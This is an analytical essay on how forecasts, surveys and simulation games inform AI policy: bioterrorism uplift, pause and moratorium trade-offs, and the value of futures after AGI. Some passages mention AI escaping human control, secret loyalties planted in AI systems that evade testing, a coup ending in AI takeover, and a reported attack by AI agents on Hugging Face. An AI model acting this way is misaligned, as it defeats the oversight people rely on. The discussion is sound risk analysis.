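
One safeguard is for AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals). The other is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85 points, or 89 percent of that increase.

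Few estimates link a number so directly to specific rules, but this one is weak evidence about existential catastrophe. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction. DNA companies can refuse a suspicious order, while an AI system that escaped human control might not need a supplier who could refuse it. One of the two safeguards also regulates an industry other than AI. The medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert predicted a fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent.

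Forecasters may not stick to their conditional estimates when the condition comes true. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' unconditional estimate should then have risen towards 1.5 percent. Yet when FRI later surveyed 77 forecasters about nearly the same event, the median was still 0.3 percent. The two surveys had different samples, and some of the second group may not have heard about o3. The definition of the event had also changed, but only to include outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate.

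Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe this second survey, which came with a rare chance to check forecasts against an experiment. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly chose which of them could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. The forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks:

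| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

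The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if newer models produced stronger results. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, their median estimate was 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in the success rate would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because making a virus is only one of the steps to an epidemic.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement and reaches estimates of a similar size. If an AI helped an extra ten in every hundred science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The report's web summary gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

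### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

If forecasters applied the same method to an AI pause, they would estimate the probability of catastrophe with a pause and without one. The difference between the two estimates would not measure the effect of the pause, because a world that adopts a pause probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't.

The difference can be misleading. Suppose there is an even chance that AI causes a frightening accident before governments decide whether to pause. An accident would make a pause more likely, and it would also be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought.

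| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| No accident | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The pause cuts the risk by a third in both cases. But a forecaster who does not yet know whether the accident will happen has to average over both:

$$\text{risk if there is a pause}=\frac{0.40\times 20\%+0.05\times 6\%}{0.40+0.05}\approx 18.4\%$$

$$\text{risk if there is none}=\frac{0.60\times 30\%+0.95\times 9\%}{0.60+0.95}\approx 17.1\%$$

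Both forecasts are correct, but the pause looks harmful because pauses happen mostly in worlds where AI is dangerous. The bias can also make a pause look more helpful than it is. The United States and China would probably need competent governments and some mutual trust to agree on a pause, and a world with those advantages would be safer even if the talks failed.

Betting on the outcome would not remove this bias. In a conditional market, bets are cancelled if the condition isn't met, so traders still have to consider what sort of world would adopt a pause. (A trader who correctly bet on extinction would also have trouble collecting.)

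It is better to ask people to hold the rest of the world fixed, for instance by imagining that a coin toss decides whether the pause happens. FRI did something similar when it told experts what AI could do before adding the safeguards. This removes the largest source of bias, though an expert might still assume that a country with DNA screening is also better at detecting outbreaks.

### One person's estimate for two futures

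Some researchers estimate the probability of disaster under each of several scenarios. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that no default path to superintelligence is safe. According to a forum summary of the interview, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand. Under Plan A, his group's proposed deal with China, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

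If the figures for "loss of control" and "total catastrophe" describe the same event, which they may not, the plan lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points. AI Futures' example of a domestic risk cap also has a 35-point drop, from 75 to 40 percent. The comparison covers the entire plan, including the slowdown, the publication of research and the inspections, so it can't isolate the effect of any single part. Kokotajlo also helped design the plan, which may have biased his estimates in its favor.

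The 15 percent applies only if governments adopt the plan, which AI Futures considers unlikely. On his figures, a campaign that made adoption one percentage point more likely would lower the overall risk by a third of a percentage point or slightly more. That is a hundredth of the effect the comparison seems to show, though the campaign could still be a very good use of a campaigner's time.

### What large surveys can say

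In October 2023, AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of a question about human extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the fourth.

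Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, according to the study's 2024 preprint. Even a clear majority for slower progress would be weak evidence about policy, because people can want a slowdown but doubt that any law could achieve it, or expect a law to slow the wrong companies.

Critics think the survey prompts respondents to think about catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who declined to take part because many questions took an "existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies that different wordings got similar answers. That is good evidence that no single odd phrase produced the result, but all four versions raised the subject of extinction. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took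 part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check can't show whether researchers who were worried about AI were more willing to answer.

Researchers seemed less worried about extinction when a survey asked them an open question. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, a team from University College London says it asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that the existential threat did not worry them much. The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about misinformation because it is already happening.

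The choice of respondents affects survey results at least as much as the wording of the questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who answered before a 2026 summit on existential security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, five times the usual figure in the AI Impacts survey. A commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but doubt that AGI is close are unlikely to attend such a summit.

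In Bostrom's model of people now alive, waiting is justified only if safety progress reaches 37 percent a year when the risk is 5 percent, but 7 percent a year is enough when the risk is 25 percent. A government could therefore use the model to support either waiting or going ahead, depending on which group of experts it believed.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, comes closer to the decision governments face. The institute asked people working in national security to compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance at which they would still push to keep the American lead. For 61 percent, their estimate of the danger was already at or above that limit. By their own standards, then, a majority should have been ready to give up some of the lead. But the result depends on personal judgements of how likely a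 catastrophe is and how much risk the lead is worth. These respondents also might not support a pause, since they had little confidence in any current or proposed measure to constrain AI.

### Which measures experts favour

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 responded. The respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks. The table gives the lowest and highest share who agreed across the four risks.

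| Measure | Experts who thought it effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The red lines resemble a pause more than any other measure in the survey, and they got less support than reporting and audits did. This doesn't mean that they would reduce risk less, because more people may agree that a measure works even if it has a smaller effect. Nearly everyone agrees that smoke alarms save lives, for example, but a sprinkler system may save more. In a sample of 76, a gap of five percentage points is also only about four people.

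The four risks, which did not include loss of human control, were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public health, including weapons of mass destruction. None of the 27 measures would limit a country's chips or stop all developers at once, so the survey cannot show how compute governance or moratoria compare with regulation.

Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to identify measures worth attempting, but it leaves out most of the difficulties that real rules have met. Several experts raised one of these anyway, warning that the quality of an assessment depends on the assessor's independence. Only six respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical obstacles. Uuk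 works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, although his co-authors also came from universities and GovAI.

### What players do in a simulated race

Policy games make participants respond to rivals, whereas survey respondents only say what they think a policy would do. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, and if a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

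Three facilitators who helped design an AI race simulation game reviewed 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies in the game almost always started to race when research was public. These companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events.

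Agreements made late in the game usually failed. Teams negotiated under time pressure and rarely found terms that suited both governments. When they did sign, one side often broke the agreement in secret. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to push AI further until safety research is complete, then continues the forbidden work. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification, though they still had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

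The games also suggest a risk of war, which the formal race models leave out. The country that was losing often attacked the winner to stop it from deploying its AI, and the facilitators say that running the games has made them much more worried about war. When players disrupted the supply of chips, often in a conflict over Taiwan, AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the world became less stable. This is a reason to count the risk of war among the possible harms of compute governance, though the players were fighting over chip factories, which is very different from enforcing an export licence.

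How players behave in a game is weak evidence of how states would behave. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so a race is partly a result of the rules. Players know that the game will end within hours, so they lose little by betraying others in the last turn, while real governments must live with the consequences. Many players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and all five conference sessions took place within the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The facilitators, who also co-wrote the study, had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

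The paper also gives few frequencies, so it can't support a claim such as "inspections halve the rate of cheating". A better test would randomly assign an inspection system to half of the games and count how often players broke their agreements with and without it. That comparison would be fair, although the players still wouldn't be real heads of government.

### How good the forecasters have been

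Since 2023, forecasters have tended to expect AI to reach milestones later than it does. FRI's experts were at least five years too late in their forecast for the virology test. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers typically saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Such a large revision in one year suggests that the older forecast was not well founded, though it doesn't prove it wrong.

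Forecasters made the opposite error about the Active Site trial, expecting AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. One trial with models from mid-2025 is weak evidence, and 2026 models are far stronger. Still, both errors would make sense if AI improves faster on tests than in practical use. In that case, a rule triggered by test scores might apply sooner than lawmakers expect, and possibly before the danger it was meant to address appears.

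The people who think most about AI scenarios have some claim to a better record. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo's group "remarkably accurate" so far. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the people behind Plan A, was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. Zvi is sympathetic to the group, and anyone who places that high has probably been lucky as well as skilled. More importantly, these were predictions about how AI would develop, so their success is only indirect evidence that the same people can predict what a treaty would do.

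Even this group is very unsure about dates. According to a comment on the survey of safety leaders, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195 in January 2026, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. With ranges that wide, it would be hard to tell, even after the fact, whether a policy had delayed superintelligence by a year or two.

Experts disagree just as widely about risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and specialists debated each other's estimates in mixed groups, after which the two types of forecaster still disagreed substantially about biological risks. In FRI's second survey, the middle half of the estimates for an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the safeguards in the first study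 cut the median risk about threefold. The range of estimates narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers, so some of the disagreement came from missing information.

A longer track record would do little to test forecasts of how a policy affects rare events. At an annual risk of 1.25 percent, an epidemic would occur about once in 80 years, and at 0.4 percent about once in 250. Even if the experts were exactly right about the safeguards, people alive today would probably not live long enough to confirm it.

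## What each instrument does to the value of a surviving future

Surveys and forecasts mostly estimate how likely a catastrophe is, not who would hold power in a world that avoided one, what those people would want, or whether anyone could correct their mistakes. These questions may matter as much as survival, but evidence on them is thin, and some of the disagreement is about ethics, which evidence can't settle.

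### Why survival may not be enough

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, opens a series of essays from the research group Forethought that makes this case. His model is much like the product (1 − *p*) × *V*, with *V* measured as a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. His own views are close to an 80 percent chance of survival and a *V* of 10 percent. On those numbers,

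$$\text{removing all the risk gains}\quad 0.2\times 10\%=2\%$$

$$\text{perfecting the surviving future gains}\quad 0.8\times 90\%=72\%$$

The shortfall in quality is therefore 36 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe. Raising *V* from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. By his formula, if *V* is 10 percent, quality is the bigger problem unless the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent or more. At the 75 percent risk in Gan's domestic race, quality is still three times as big a problem as survival.

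The result is much more sensitive to *V*. Someone who thinks a free, rich and healthy world would be 90 percent as good as possible should consider the risk of catastrophe more than twice as big a problem. MacAskill thinks such a world might fall far short of the best one, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how much a policy can do about it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel. It estimates that the quality problem is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, these figures would make work on quality about 100 times more valuable, but the essay claims only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is sensible given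 how uncertain the estimates are.

One commenter on MacAskill's post notes that survival is good only if the future is good, and that a future full of suffering digital minds might be worse than none, whereas the model assumes that *V* is positive. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* thinks people agree far more about what to avoid than about what to seek. MacAskill partly answers this by aiming for "viatopia" instead of any particular utopia. Viatopia is a state of society with little existential risk, in which many moral views can flourish and people make big decisions carefully. Others would postpone the question of what to aim for until a safe superintelligence can help answer it, which works only if the people who control the superintelligence want that help.

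A selection effect can also make the futures that a policy rescues worth less than average. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a *V* of 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a *V* of 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If a policy prevents a catastrophe, the world it saved is almost certainly the badly run one, so the expected *V* of the rescued future is 1.9 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent across both worlds. A commenter objected that competition causes much of the danger from AI but has also caused much of human progress, so a world that barely survives might be unusually good. The commenter added that a world under "a single leviathan" might be safer but worse. MacAskill agreed that competition had driven progress historically, doubted that this would hold after AGI, and said he was "really torn" about centralisation.

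### Power in fewer hands

Several instruments centralise power. Licensing limits the most advanced work to developers the government approves. State control of compute lets officials decide who can train a model, and a single national project puts the models and the decisions in one organisation. All of these could lower the risk of catastrophe, because fewer developers would be racing and inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor.

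*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that beat top experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace those soldiers and officials. Leaders could make the AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could plant a secret loyalty that tests fail to find, or a few people could keep the strongest systems for their own use. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, who are mostly the same people who would run a national project.

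Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of the danger of concentrated power. A single project would end the race among Western companies. But China might speed up in response, and Forethought adds that a project created to beat China could be politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. Licensing several developers under common safety rules is a much milder measure, since no single organisation controls the technology.

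The main objection is that power will concentrate whatever governments do. Forethought expects human labour to lose its value soon after AGI and the best thinking to go to whoever can buy the most compute. Voluntary commitments do nothing to prevent this, and they leave decisions with the people who make them now. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies, and a few people within them, already determine how AI systems use their discretion. The fair comparison is therefore between concentrated power under public law and under private management.

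The design of an instrument can reduce the danger. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and they want governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea, but proposes that Congress create an expert board with the power to block new training runs. She also wants a division of the project to prepare for an internal power grab, but that seems the wrong place for the job if the project's leaders are the ones grabbing power.

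Past emergency powers and licensing regimes make it plausible that powers over AI would outlast their purpose and protect incumbents. Egypt's state of emergency, declared after President Sadat's assassination in 1981, lasted until 2012. India's emergency of 1975, by contrast, ended after 21 months, when voters removed the government that had imposed it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airline from 1938 until Congress deregulated air travel in 1978. These cases don't show how often such powers persist or protect incumbents, because people remember the worst examples. They may also be too reassuring, since India's voters and America's would-be airlines could push back in ways that might not work against a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour.

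Concentration of power can also affect survival. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could hardly ask other humans to help keep the AI under control. An attempted coup might therefore end in a takeover by the AI itself.

### Who gets there first, and in what state

A rule that slows only the leading country may change who shapes the future. Suppose, as an invented example, that a surviving future is worth 12 percent of the best feasible one if a democracy develops superintelligence first, and 6 percent if an autocracy does. A pause by the democracy reduces its chance of being first from 80 to 50 percent, so *V* falls from 10.8 to 9 percent. If the chance of survival was 80 percent before the pause, it would have to rise to 96 percent to offset the loss. If the autocracy's future were worth 10 percent instead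 of 6, a rise to just over 84 percent would be enough.

People who agree about Chinese AI policy can thus disagree about a unilateral pause because they disagree about how bad a future led by China would be. That disagreement is partly factual, about what the Chinese government would do with such power and whether it would change, and partly ethical, about how much political freedom is worth.

Export controls instead protect the leader. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists them among the ways to keep autocracies from dominating the world after AGI. But it also warns against dominance by any single country, because a democracy might not stay one once its government no longer needed human workers or soldiers. It suggests strengthening other democracies' role in the chip supply chain, where Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are already essential. The United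 States could also promise to share the benefits. If superintelligence makes the world enormously richer, a guaranteed 80 percent of the gains is better than an 80 percent chance of getting all of them.

How the leader gets there also matters. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and make the balance of power hard to judge, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Both sides might then enter a war expecting to win. A nuclear war that left enough survivors for humanity to recover could still destroy many of the leading democracies, a loss that an estimate of extinction risk would not include.

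History suggests that arrangements people make in a hurry can last for decades, so even a race that stays peaceful could leave bad institutions behind. The American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, for example, dates from the 1940s and is still in place. But West Germany and Japan adopted democratic constitutions in the same decade, so the historical record doesn't show that a hostile transition must end badly.

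A common rule would help by making the transition less frantic. Forethought thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want such a rule if progress became explosive, because an economy that doubled every six months could upset any political order, including their own. But if the two countries cooperate only by sharing control between themselves, everyone else could end up with less say than in a race.

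### Time to think

Slowing down AI could postpone many decisions that might be hard to reverse, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may claim resources in space. Waiting has option value if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. A ten-year delay would not raise *V* if nobody used it to study these questions, and it may give the people already in power more time to secure their position.

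Forethought also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A treaty on AI could work the same way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends interim terms for any AGI project that might turn into a world government.

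Not everyone who wants to keep options open favours delay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build the capacity to regulate, meaning expert staff, access to information and flexible legal powers, while imposing almost no burden on AI companies for now. They argue that building this capacity takes years, so governments can't wait until the dangers are obvious to start. They oppose a treaty prohibiting frontier AI and a moratorium on data centres. They also argue that rules made too early tend to fit badly and are hard to remove, citing a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

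The argument about sticky rules is good, but it also applies to their own proposal. Flexible powers and detailed information about AI companies would also be useful to a government that wanted to abuse them, and later officials would inherit both. Their strategy also assumes that governments will recognise when to act and still have time to do so. If AI progress speeds up as much as the AI Futures Project expects, a well-prepared regulator might have only months. The two sides agree on the value of keeping options open, but whether it is better to prepare or to slow down depends mostly on how fast AI is forecast to progress.

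### A pause that never ends

A moratorium could also close options by lasting indefinitely. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's proposal for a halt) put the chance of an indefinite ban at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a ban as legal restrictions with no fixed end that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments might choose one openly, create one by accident through impossibly strict rules, or keep extending a short pause. Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause would be especially easy to extend, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe and the overhang would make restarting more frightening every year.

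Barnett then argues that a long ban would need intrusive policing everywhere. He estimated that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and cited a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves about every nine months. So if a ban on chipmaking raised the price of computation elevenfold, cheaper hardware alone could cancel the increase in about a decade. Both trends together, if they continued, would cancel it in about two years. Eventually a small group could train a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, and governments could stop it only by watching nearly everyone. He fears that the damage would outlast the ban, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

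This is the strongest argument that a moratorium could reduce conditional value, but it has weak points. Barnett argues that every country would have a huge incentive to break the ban, which makes the ban more likely to collapse than to become permanent. The lasting harm occurs only if governments keep extending the pause and then build a police state instead of letting it lapse, and he gives a probability only for the long ban. The amount of policing needed also depends on the length of the pause. While dangerous training still needs large data centres, inspectors can watch those and leave homes alone, so the argument is much weaker against a three-year pause than a thirty-year one.

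An expiry clause would be of limited help. Germany's suspension also had an end date, and the government changed its plans before that date arrived. But such a clause does force lawmakers to defend an extension in public.

Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. Writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak, and he expected companies to train AI systems to be unusually selfless. That expectation looks less reliable after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though one incident is far from proof that a catastrophe is imminent.

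### One moratorium, two directions

A strict global moratorium, for example, can lower both the probability of catastrophe and the value of a surviving future. The numbers in this table are invented, and *V* is again a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

| What happens | Chance | Catastrophe probability | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | – | 20% | 10% |
| The moratorium ends as planned and governments dismantle the monitoring | 50% | 8% | 11% |
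| The moratorium never ends and the monitoring becomes permanent | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| The moratorium collapses into a race | 20% | 35% | 8% |

On average, the moratorium cuts the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 12.5 percent. But the average *V* of a surviving future falls from 10 to 8.3 percent, and the expected value of the whole future falls as well, from 8 percent to

$$0.5\times 0.92\times 11\%+0.3\times 0.95\times 4\%+0.2\times 0.65\times 8\%\approx 7.2\%$$

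If the chance of collapse stays at 20 percent, the moratorium is worthwhile only when the chance that it never ends is below 18 percent. An effective expiry clause could therefore determine whether the same moratorium is worthwhile.

The initial danger matters just as much. If every catastrophe probability in the table were two and a half times higher, the future would be worth 5 percent without a moratorium and about 5.7 percent with one.

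Two people could accept all the probabilities and still disagree about the last column. Someone who thinks any future with billions of reasonably contented people is about equally good would look only at the risk and support the moratorium. Someone who thinks a future without freedom is hardly worth having would value a future under permanent monitoring at close to zero and oppose the moratorium more strongly.

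MacAskill notes that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a real chance of a near-perfect future may be worth more than a guarantee of a fairly good one. This weakens the usual objection to autocracy, that the autocrat might turn out badly, at least for resources beyond the solar system. He calls this a worry about his own intuitions and still leans strongly towards liberal institutions. People also disagree about whose lives should count. In an exchange quoted in the discussion of MacAskill's post, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would side with invading aliens who could be happier on Earth than humans are. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would. Someone with Singer's view could consider a world in which happy digital minds outnumber and outvote humans a great success, while many others would call it a catastrophe.
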